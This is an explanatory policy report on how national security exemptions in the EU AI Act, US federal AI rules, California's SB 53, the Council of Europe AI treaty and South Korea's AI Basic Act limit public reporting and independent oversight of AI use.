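# National security exemptions in AI laws and what they remove from public view

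## What AI laws make public, and four ways an exemption removes it

A national security exemption in an AI law frees military, intelligence and similar uses of AI from some or all of the law's duties. Many of those duties concern information. In Europe and the United States, public bodies must now list AI that they use, and developers of the most powerful models must assess the dangers, describe their safety measures and report serious failures. Most of these rules exempt national security in some form, but the exemptions vary widely in their wording and in how much information they remove from public view.

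### Models, systems, uses and tests

An AI model is the trained core of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, which the developer has adjusted using data, and the structure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Legislators need a more precise definition, and they usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) classifies a model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and includes later rounds of training in the count.

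An exemption for "AI systems" may leave duties on AI models in place. Under Recital 97 of the EU Act, part of the explanatory preamble (in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, proposes much the same division but finds existing definitions vague about this boundary. A Chinese court also separated the two when it convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat over obscene output, placing the fault in the system they had built and not in the underlying model.

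A use is one job that an organisation gives to a system, such as sorting benefit claims. US agencies list these as "use cases", and a single system can have dozens of them. A test measures what a model or system can do, or how it fails, before or after release. Exemptions apply to different items among these. The EU exclusion depends on a system's purpose, the US inventory leaves out AI inside certain government information systems, and the most recent US secrecy concerns a test.

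### What reaches the public, and who reads it

Much of what the US government must tell the public about its AI is required by one memorandum, M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It requires federal agencies to post a yearly inventory of their AI use cases. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, runs the reporting. Before agencies deploy AI for "high-impact" uses, where its output is a principal basis for decisions that affect people's rights or safety, they must also test it and write an impact assessment.

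The EU Act relies on a database where suppliers and public authorities register systems in high-risk fields such as hiring. The California law is aimed at companies, and requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

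| Information | Who must produce it | Who gets to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Use case inventory (US) | Federal agencies, except the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies | The public |
| Register of high-risk systems (EU) | Suppliers and public authorities | The public, except for entries on law enforcement, migration and border control |
| Impact assessments (US) | Agencies with high-impact uses | Officials; the public gets summaries of any waivers |
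| Safety framework and transparency report (California) | Large frontier developers | The public, minus redactions |
| Documentation of model tests (EU) | Developers of general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Reports of serious incidents (EU, California) | Developers of frontier models | The AI Office; California's Office of Emergency Services |

Full test records and incident reports, which matter most to anyone worried about a dangerous model, go to officials in confidence. In California, the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will instead send the legislature and the governor anonymised totals once a year from 2027. Most of the EU register is still to come. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027. It also simplified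 registration for systems whose suppliers judge them not to be high-risk, but kept the requirement to register them, partly for public accountability.

The inventories have existed the longest. According to the trade outlet FedScoop, they began with an executive order in the final days of the first Trump administration, and Congress wrote them into statute in 2022. Early editions were late, inconsistent and sometimes wrong. A typical inventory today is small. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, for example, is a web page with a 27-kilobyte spreadsheet and a few companion files.

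Auditors, researchers and journalists use these files, though few other citizens will ever open one. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, used the inventories of 11 agencies to show that reported AI uses had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, most research and journalism on the subject is based on the consolidated list that OMB releases.

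### Classification and freedom of information

In the United States, an authorized official classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to how much damage its disclosure could do to national security. Readers then need a clearance at that level and a need to know the material for their work. European governments have similar systems. If a test of an AI model is classified, many of the people best able to judge the test, such as academics and sometimes the engineers who built the model, cannot see it, and those who have seen it cannot discuss it in public. However, classification applies to information rather than whole agencies, and even an intelligence service holds many unclassified documents.

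The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a US federal agency for its records and sue if the agency refuses. One exemption covers properly classified information, and another covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which may well include a developer's test results. An agency can sometimes decline even to confirm that a record exists. FOIA also applies only to agencies, so it doesn't cover a company's internal files unless the government has a copy. Much of the value of a published inventory is that people can use it without already knowing enough to ask for a record, as a FOIA requester must.

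### The four forms

A scope exclusion puts a class of uses outside a law altogether. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service therefore does not have to register such a system under the Act.

Under a separate regime, the uses follow different rules, and reports usually go to more senior officials instead of the public. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs officials to write a governance policy, with its own reporting requirements, for AI in "national security systems", which are roughly the information systems that serve intelligence, military command and weapons, or that hold classified material. For example, the memorandum itself requires an agency head who grants an exception to keep a contractor that has repeatedly breached its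 policies to report this in writing to two White House assistants within 30 days, but it contains no matching duty to tell the public.

A disclosure exemption leaves the duty to assess or report in place but lets someone withhold the result. A developer in California may redact parts of its safety framework if national security requires it. The developer must then describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as national security permits, and keep the full text for five years.

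The fourth form is the unpublished rule, which outsiders know exists but cannot read. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define the term. In a post that Breaking Defense (2026) quoted, Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that developers can neither see the benchmark nor contest it. That may be slightly too strong, since officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the officials decide whether to do so.

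Real exemptions often combine these forms. M-25-21 has a scope exclusion for AI that is a component of a national security system. NSPM-11 places that AI under a separate regime, and the White House also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, which is an unpublished rule. An analyst's AI tool can therefore be missing from the public inventory and subject to other rules, some of which the public cannot read.

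Only the scope exclusion removes the duty itself. Under the other forms, someone still has to write the assessment or run the test, so a document exists and may surface years later through an audit, a declassification or a lawsuit. Where the law imposes no duty, an agency may still keep careful records, but an outsider has no grounds to assume that it did. The exclusion affects only the law that contains it, so constitutional protections and surveillance statutes, for instance, still apply to an intelligence agency.

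### Public reporting and outside review

Public reporting is information that a law or policy causes someone to publish. Outside review is examination by people independent of both the agency that uses a model and the company that supplies it. Either can exist without the other, though people tend to conflate them when debating secrecy.

Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, was to get access to major new models for testing before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. By contrast, anyone can read the inventories, but no outsider has to check the entries first. Agencies fill them in themselves, and Brookings found that some offices are unsure what to report and in how much detail.

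The Executive Office of the President requires an independent reviewer for each high-impact assessment, but that reviewer works inside the agency and need only have had no part in developing the AI. This may catch careless work, but it is not outside review in the sense used here.

Publication and review by people with security clearances also do different jobs, so each can only partly replace the other. A cleared reviewer can examine material that no government would publish, and can do so before harm occurs. Publication lets people whom nobody appointed, including those the AI's decisions affect, examine the information and compare agencies and years.

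### One model, three customers

Suppose a developer sells the same general-purpose model to three customers. Members of the public use it through a chat application. A civilian government department uses it to sort applications for benefits. An intelligence agency uses it in one office to summarise intercepted messages and in another to draft job advertisements.

The developer's safety framework and transparency report describe the model, so they apply to all three customers if all three receive the same model. If the agency gets an altered version, such as one that refuses fewer requests, the public documents no longer describe what its analysts use. Only the ministry has to list its use, because no register records what people ask a chatbot and the US inventory doesn't cover the agency. European legislators anticipated sales to both civilian and security customers. Under Recital 24 of the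 EU Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide *Article 2 Scope* sets out in full, a system sold for both purposes is covered by the law, but the agency's own use of it for national security is not.

The example also shows why the effect of an exemption is hard to measure. An exemption hides only what someone would otherwise have published. If OMB deleted the inventory's exclusions, the agency would have to list its job advertisements, but the work on intercepts would almost certainly stay out of the public version because it is classified under older secrecy law. Tests raise the same difficulty. EU developers hand over their test documentation in confidence whoever the customer is, so a national security exemption from that duty would directly remove little from public view. It would instead prevent the AI Office from reviewing the documentation.

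The part that is public doesn't offer a steady baseline either. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 inventory at 3,611 uses and the growth over 2024 at 105%, whereas Brookings puts the growth at 69%. The difference comes from the 2024 total, which GovExec counts as 1,757 uses and FedScoop as 2,133. Some of the growth may reflect better reporting, and NASA's count rose by roughly 2,260% to 425 uses. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the data for Brookings, whether the rise reflected new uses or improved reporting, she answered: "It's probably both and also NASA." The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to file an inventory, so nobody can infer their use of AI from the trend among the agencies that do.

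## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military, defence and national security uses

The EU AI Act's exclusion for security uses is in Article 2(3). Legislators did not change its three subparagraphs when they amended the Act in July 2026, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Most of the hard cases depend on two of the article's words, "exclusively" and "systems".

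### The three subparagraphs

Under the first subparagraph, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law, and it cannot affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body a state entrusts with the work. The limit to areas within EU law adds little, because the EU can legislate only where the treaties let it. The Act rests on the EU's powers over the internal market and data protection. The protection for national security powers is more useful to governments. It mentions neither AI systems nor exclusive purposes, so a government whose case doesn't fit the second subparagraph could still try to rely on the first.

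The second subparagraph excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act treats these as separate events. A supplier, or "provider", places a system on the market when it first offers it in the EU, for money or free. It puts a system into service when it supplies it for first use or starts using its own. Use covers everything the customer, or "deployer", does with the system from then on. The words "in so far" allow the exclusion to cover one event and not another, so the Act can apply to a product when its maker sells it but not when an army uses it.

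The third subparagraph deals with output from abroad. The Act normally covers foreign providers and deployers if their system's output is used in the EU, but not if that output is used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An ally's AI supplier therefore doesn't come under the Act just because an EU intelligence service receives threat assessments generated by its system.

### Recital 24 and the treaty

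*Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the reasons for the exclusion. Recitals are not binding in themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The reasoning starts from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which requires the EU to respect the essential functions of its member states and leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each. The treaty also lists law and order among those functions, but does not call it a "sole responsibility". It therefore matters a great deal whether a given use of AI counts as national security or ordinary policing.

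The drafters added that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military and defence uses, particularly for AI in the use of lethal force. For the national security exclusion, they cited the operational needs of national security work and the national rules that already govern it. However, a member state with no rules on AI in its intelligence services gets the same exclusion as one with detailed legislation.

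### How national security entered the text

The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The national security exclusion came from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate. That November, after 18 governments had sent written comments, Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, drafted a partial compromise that explicitly excluded national security. In its progress report, the Council presented the change as a clarification of scope and cited Article 4(2), but named the wrong treaty.

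Civil society groups objected almost at once. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, described the new wording in *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights* as part of a trend towards loopholes for surveillance. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, or ECNL (2022), said the text was unclear about whether the Act would cover a private company that developed a system on its own initiative, with no public contract, to sell to governments for military use only. It also said the text did not make clear whether military activities included peacekeeping and conflict prevention.

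The governments kept the exclusion in their negotiating position of November 2022. eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* lists national security, defence and military purposes as outside the scope, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributes this to the wishes of "a number of Member States". The European Parliament's position of June 2023 still excluded only military purposes, so the two sides had to settle the matter in the final negotiations, which they did largely in the governments' favour.

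France appears to have pressed hardest. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* uses more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors to describe how French officials engineered amendments. Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions* reports that countries led by France were still trying to influence parts of the agreed text after the political deal, before the ambassadors' vote on 2 February 2024.

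The documents are good evidence of who wanted what, but the journalists' account of the consequences is less convincing. They wrote that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations. However, the Act covers policing, and a police force would be exempt only if its purpose really was national security. The more realistic worry is that nobody outside the government may be able to check whether it was.

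### "Exclusively" in practice

The European Commission gave its first official reading of the exclusion in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Under this reading, the exclusion depends on the purpose of the activity, regardless of whether a ministry, an intelligence service or a company carries it out. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

Under Recital 24, the exclusion exempts military, defence and national security customers from the Act's duties, but not a seller that also supplies civilian customers. The Commission gives the example of a company that offers facial recognition for both law enforcement and national security.

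A seller might try to get round this by changing how it labels its product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make that difficult, because officials would judge a system's purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents together. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help a provider whose marketing promotes the disclaimed use. The draft concerns high-risk uses, but a "national security only" label would presumably fail for the same reason if the company also pitched the product to police.

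Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, argues that suppliers who serve both the civilian and national security markets will have to develop one system that complies with the Act and another that doesn't. This seems too strong, since a supplier can sell the compliant version to everyone. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that systems built only for national security will be profitable, and suggests that the exclusion may turn out to be more of a power play than a working rule. That is plausible for providers, but it understates the effect on deployers. Under the last sentence of Recital 24, an agency can take an unmodified civilian system and use it for national security outside the Act's scope.

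If a police force borrows an army's image-recognition system for a week, the Act applies for that week. The force must make sure that the system complies, and the European Commission expects it to check before the first use. This could be hard because the supplier never had to write the documentation that the Act requires. Under Article 25, an organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes over the provider's obligations. The European Union strengthened that article in 2026 to require the original provider to give the new one technical documents and describe known failures. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one, which gives military suppliers a reason to say so in every contract.

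The Act clearly does not apply when an intelligence agency asks a private operator to run live facial recognition to gather intelligence. The final wording also seems to exclude military products that companies develop without a contract, a case ECNL had asked about, if the companies market them only for military purposes. Peacekeeping is less certain. Recital 24 refers to military and defence activities beyond lethal force, which probably includes soldiers on a peacekeeping mission, but using the same system for humanitarian purposes would bring it back under the Act.

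The Commission considers the activities of Frontex, the EU's border agency, and Europol, its police agency, to be covered by the Act, because the treaty reserves national security to the member states and an EU agency is not a member state. The Act also covers national border guards when they control migration, but their governments could still claim a national security purpose for some of the work, such as screening travellers for terrorist suspects. Critics of the exclusion have said they expect abuse in border management.

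### Where national security ends

The exclusion assumes that people can recognise a national security purpose. The EU Court of Justice has defined national security as a state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures. Road safety and the administration of justice do not qualify.

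EU law describes public security much as it describes national security, as protection from a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A terrorist plot fits both descriptions, but the AI Act excludes national security uses and regulates the prevention of threats to public security as law enforcement.

The EU's Court of Justice distinguishes national security from public security by how serious and specific the threat is. A threat to national security must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, whereas public security concerns the general and permanent risk of disturbances and crimes, including serious ones. Judges can apply this test to a surveillance order after the event, but, as Verfassungsblog points out, nobody can apply it to a product on the day it goes on sale. A monitoring tool might be introduced in response to a particular plot and then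 stay in routine use for years, with no clear date on which its purpose changed.

The line is harder to draw when one agency does both intelligence and police work. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, also investigates crimes, so the Act could apply to the same software in one case and not in the next. Member states' laws also have no common definition of national security, and each government decides in the first instance what its security interests are. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over Pegasus, a phone spyware program, as a bad precedent of governments invoking national security to keep out EU oversight.

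### The data retention rulings

The strongest legal challenge to the exclusion comes from two judgments of 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned a British power to order telecoms operators to give the intelligence agencies bulk data about their customers' communications. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made operators retain such data on all their customers. Several governments argued that Article 4(2) put these measures outside EU law because they served national security.

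The Court disagreed. It accepted that member states define their own essential security interests, but held that a national security aim alone does not exempt a measure from EU law. The EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications applied because the states had imposed duties on private companies. It would not have applied if agencies had intercepted the communications themselves without imposing any duty on the companies. The Court did allow governments to order bulk retention for a limited period when they face a serious, genuine threat to national security, if a court or an independent body can review the order.

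Verfassungsblog concludes that the AI Act conflicts with these judgments. On this reading, the treaty exempts only purely governmental activity, while Article 2(3) also exempts private companies, and a regulation cannot override the treaty. The governments evidently chose the wording deliberately, because they had proposed almost identical wording for a new privacy regulation in 2021, soon after they lost in court. If the argument is right, the exclusion is much narrower, because agencies buy much of their AI from industry and only systems that they build and run themselves would clearly remain outside the Act.

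A good reply is that the Court was interpreting a directive that already covered telecoms operators, and deciding whether Article 4(2) stopped it from applying. It did not hold that EU legislators must regulate everything the treaties allow them to. Legislators who were free not to pass an AI Act could presumably pass one that leaves out certain systems. The facts also differ, because the British, French and Belgian laws compelled companies to process their customers' data, whereas an agency that buys a tool for summarising documents does not compel anyone.

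The reply seems stronger, at least for ordinary purchases, and the words "regardless of the type of entity" will probably stand. Courts are more likely to use the judgments to narrow the exclusion in particular cases. A court could use the definition from *La Quadrature du Net* to reject a government's claim that routine policing is national security. It could also refuse to apply the exclusion where a state orders a private company to run an AI system on its customers' data, a situation close to that in the 2020 cases.

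In that last situation, data protection law would often still apply. The EU's general data protection law and its police counterpart have their own national security exclusions, but the 2020 judgments limit those, so they still cover much of the data that companies or police forces originally collected. The European Convention on Human Rights has no national security exclusion. These laws may protect the people whose data an agency uses, but none of them requires the agency to publish a list of its AI systems, so they restore little of the public reporting that the AI Act's exclusion removes.

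A test case may not come soon. A year after the Act's prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action over them against police or anyone else, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### Whether the exclusion covers models

Under the Act, providers of general-purpose models have duties such as documenting tests and reporting incidents to the AI Office. The military, defence and national security exclusions in the second and third subparagraphs of Article 2(3) refer only to "AI systems", while two neighbouring exclusions, for scientific research and for development work before release, refer to "AI systems or AI models". The natural inference is that legislators named models where they wanted to exclude them, and that the provider of a frontier model on the EU market keeps its duties even if its customers include intelligence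 agencies.

The drafting history weakens this inference a little. Slovenia's compromise of November 2021, which introduced the national security exclusion, also proposed to leave general-purpose AI out of the law unless someone combined it with a high-risk application, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). The first drafters had no reason to mention models in the exclusion because they didn't intend to regulate them, so the omission may be left over from that draft rather than deliberate. Still, courts start from the text, which is fairly clear.

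A harder case is a model that a company trains for one ministry and sells to nobody else. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and does not require a second customer. Read literally, the Act would exclude the finished system but still cover the model inside it. A government would certainly reply that supervision of such a model by an EU office affects its powers over national security, and that the first subparagraph, which protects those powers, does not mention systems. The government would probably win that argument for a bespoke model. The argument looks weak for a commercial frontier model, because the provider must produce the documentation whether or not any agency buys the model.

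A ministry that trains a model for its own use supplies it to no one. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies in that position that a model can fall under the Act even if they never release it. A ministry that uses its model only for defence or national security can still rely on the first subparagraph.

The Act also excludes any research, testing or development of AI systems and models before they reach the market, except tests in real-world conditions. This exclusion does not depend on security, so an agency that examines an unreleased model in a laboratory can rely on it without claiming a national security purpose.

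### What falls away, and from when

None of the Act's duties or prohibitions apply to a use that the exclusion covers. For high-risk systems, the duties include registration, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and incident reports. Without the exclusion, public bodies would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before deploying most such systems. The AI Act does not stop an intelligence service from building a facial recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, although it forbids police forces and companies to do so.

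Many of these duties do not yet bind anyone. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses including hiring, benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation deferred only the first three sections of the relevant chapter, so it did not formally postpone the duty to register, which is in the fifth. But the first section contains the criteria that make a system high-risk, and until they apply, providers and authorities have nothing they must register as high-risk.

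| Duty that an excluded use escapes | Who sees the result | When it applies to other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Nobody routinely, apart from reports on live facial recognition | Since 2 February 2025; two further bans since 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | The people concerned | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Registration of high-risk systems | The public, except for police, migration and border entries | In practice from 2 December 2027 |
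| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | A national authority; the public gets a summary in the register | From 2 December 2027 |
| Reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems | A national authority | In practice from 2 December 2027 |

Older systems have more time to comply. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The large EU databases for borders, visas and asylum have until the end of 2030, according to the European Commission's draft. The amendments did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models and, according to the reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rolled back nothing already in force.

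The exclusion currently keeps almost nothing out of the public register, because the duty to register systems hasn't begun. For now, it mostly affects the conduct of security agencies, by freeing them from the Act's prohibitions and from the safeguards attached to the exceptions to those prohibitions.

Under the Act, police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a short list of purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. They need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, and must register the system and notify regulators of each use. National authorities then report to the Commission, which publishes yearly figures. The Act requires none of this when an intelligence service uses the same system in the same place for national security, and the published figures do not include that use.

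### The non-public part of the register

Unlike the systems intelligence services use, the high-risk systems of police and migration authorities remain within the Act, but under Article 49(4) their entries go into a secure, non-public section of the EU database. Only the Commission and certain national authorities, mainly data protection regulators, can read that section.

The entries are also shorter. Providers leave out the description of the data a system uses and its operating logic. Police and migration authorities leave out the summary of their fundamental rights assessment, which other public bodies have to include, so a regulator who wants the assessment must get it another way.

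This is a disclosure exemption. For an outsider, its immediate effect is much like that of the exclusion, since neither a police force's risk-scoring tool nor an intelligence service's will appear on the public website. But a regulator still knows that the police tool exists, and can count such systems, compare countries and investigate a system after a complaint. Parliaments can ask the regulator for totals. The Act provides no entry or regulator for excluded uses.

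The arrangement also weakens the argument that the exclusion was needed to protect operational secrets. Police work against terrorism and organised crime involves such secrets too, and legislators protected them with a closed register and shorter entries. They could have done the same for intelligence services, but that would have given an EU institution a view of national intelligence work, and governments objected to that at least as much as to publicity.

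### The three customers under the Act

The developer in the earlier example sells one model to the public, a benefits department and an intelligence agency, which uses it for intercepts and job advertisements. If the developer presents its chatbot as suitable for practically anything, it would count as a high-risk system under the European Commission's draft, with the duties that follow, even though one of the customers is an intelligence agency.

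The civilian department will have to assess the effect on applicants' rights and register its use in an entry the public can read, probably from December 2027. The agency's work on intercepts is clearly excluded, so it will produce no entry, assessment or incident report from the agency. It is unclear whether the developer must report a serious failure during that work, and the developer may never hear of one.

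The job advertisements are harder to classify, because recruitment is not obviously a national security purpose. A test based on purpose therefore leaves them inside the Act even though an intelligence agency writes them. This changes little in practice, because drafting an advertisement is not a high-risk use and the agency has nothing to register. But if the agency used the same system to filter applicants, the use would be high-risk, and in principle the agency would have to register it like any other public employer. Most governments would probably respond that choosing intelligence officers is itself part of national security.

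## National security exclusions in the Council of Europe treaty and other countries' rules

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The treaty's national security exclusion is looser than the AI Act's, and so far only the EU has ratified it. Each party must make sure that its public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, that someone documents the risks, that people can complain, and that an independent body oversees compliance. For private companies, a party can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen.

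### National security and national defence in Article 3

Article 3 treats national security and national defence differently. Under paragraph 2, a party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to AI activities related to the protection of its national security interests, though a government may still apply it to its intelligence services. Paragraph 4 excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the treaty altogether. That phrase comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

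The words "related to" are broader than the EU Act's "exclusively", because an activity could relate to national security and also serve other aims. The explanatory report narrows the exclusion somewhat, applying it only "if and insofar" as the activity relates to national security, so the treaty still covers the other uses of a dual-use system. The treaty also covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, unless national security interests are at stake. As in the EU Act, the exclusion applies whether an agency or a contractor does the work. However, the report is not an authoritative interpretation, and a government could read the exclusion more broadly.

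*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls paragraph 2 a "blanket exemption", but misquotes it as covering the protection of "national interests", which would include trade policy and much else. The treaty's phrase, "national security interests", is undefined but much narrower.

### What the condition requires

Paragraph 2 applies "with the understanding that" the excluded activities are consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions and processes. Paragraph 4 has no similar wording, but international law still applies to military uses of AI.

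According to the explanatory report, human rights law requires any interference with a right in security work to have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. The interference must also be necessary and proportionate where the relevant human rights treaties require it. Governments already had these obligations, and the exclusion frees them from the procedures that the AI treaty adds, such as documenting risks, giving affected people enough information to contest a decision, and independent oversight of compliance. An intelligence service could therefore satisfy the condition without anyone outside the government learning that it uses AI.

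A draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December 2023 contained four options on national security, three of them stricter than the final text. Those three allowed the exemption only "if" the activities complied with international law, so a government that broke human rights law would arguably have lost the exemption. The final wording, "with the understanding that", reads more like an expectation that the parties have of each other. The same three options also covered only "essential" security interests, and one of them required the activities to be necessary for protecting those interests. The final text has neither limit. The fourth option would have been more generous to governments in one respect, because it let each party decide for itself which measures were necessary.

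The negotiators also dropped a duty that would have applied to civilian agencies. Under the draft, parties would have had to require, "where appropriate", the publication of information about efforts to assess and reduce risks. The final Article 16 requires documentation of risks but not publication. The treaty still calls for "adequate" transparency, which each party can define, but it creates nothing like the US inventory or the EU register. Its security exclusion therefore removes little direct public reporting, but it also removes independent oversight, which is a more serious loss.

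### How the clause survived

Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, attended several of the negotiating committee's plenary meetings and describes the negotiations in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The committee met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024, with 68 representatives of civil society and industry taking part as observers. But only potential parties to the treaty could attend the drafting group, which met before the plenaries. That group settled some of the final compromises on scope at the very end of the negotiations, and the plenary had no time for a meaningful debate.

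*Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), by the Conference of International NGOs, which represents civil society at the Council of Europe, points out that the United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members were also negotiating the treaty, and that the European Convention on Human Rights does not bind them. This weakens the argument that the exclusion did little harm because the European Convention would apply anyway. The UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also limits what its parties may do in the name of security, but it has no court like the one in Strasbourg that can issue binding judgments.

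Ævarsdóttir also argued that the Council of Europe was not legally required to leave national security out of its AI treaty, and the argument seems hard to answer. EU legislators could say that their treaty leaves national security to the member states, but the Council of Europe has no such limit, and its human rights convention already covers security measures. The Council of Europe had a somewhat better reason for leaving out defence, since its own statute does so, although Ævarsdóttir replied that human rights treaties still apply to military activities.

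The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), adopted in April, asked governments to delete the defence paragraph and to replace paragraph 2 with a right to "restrict" the treaty's application where activities were necessary for national security or defence. The treaty would then have applied to intelligence services by default, and a government would have needed a reason for each restriction. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights had also said that any exemption should be necessary and proportionate. The governments adopted the treaty a month later without either change.

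The final text doesn't require a government to tell anyone when it relies on paragraph 2. Parties must report periodically on how they apply the treaty to public authorities and how they deal with private companies, but, as Ævarsdóttir observed, this duty does not extend to the security exemption. Other parties and the public will therefore not learn how often a government uses the exemption.

One defence of the compromise is that a stricter treaty would have attracted fewer countries. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* (2024) describes this as a common trade-off in human rights treaties. It also describes ratification by the US Senate as doubtful, even after the concessions. By its account, these included looser rules for private companies, which the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had sought.

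### A treaty not yet in force

So far the concessions have brought signatures but hardly any ratifications. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed no other ratification in late October.

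To take effect, the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Even if the other four ratifications came in December 2026, the treaty would take effect in April 2027 at the earliest. Until it does, Article 3 removes nothing from public view, because the duties it would lift do not bind any government.

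The treaty may change little for companies in the EU. The EU declared on ratification that it would apply the treaty to private actors through the AI Act, so in practice whether a supplier is exempt will depend mainly on the Act's own national security exclusion.

### Four national rules

National governments base their exemptions on different tests. Some exempt a use because of its purpose, others because of the institution responsible for it or the system on which it runs. For the intelligence agency in the earlier example, a purpose test would exempt the intercept summaries but probably not the job advertisements, whereas an institution test would exempt both. Under a system test, the outcome would depend on whether the two offices share a system.

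**South Korea.** The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily. Article 4, which sets the Act's scope, excludes AI that is developed and used only for national defence or national security and that a presidential decree specifies. A civil society report by APC and Jinbonet (2025) lists this exclusion among the most controversial parts of the law.

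The wording is narrower than the EU's in one respect. Read literally, it would not cover an ordinary commercial system that an agency uses for national security, because the maker did not develop it only for security. The government must also state in a published decree what kinds of AI qualify, but the Act does not require an agency to announce that a particular system qualifies.

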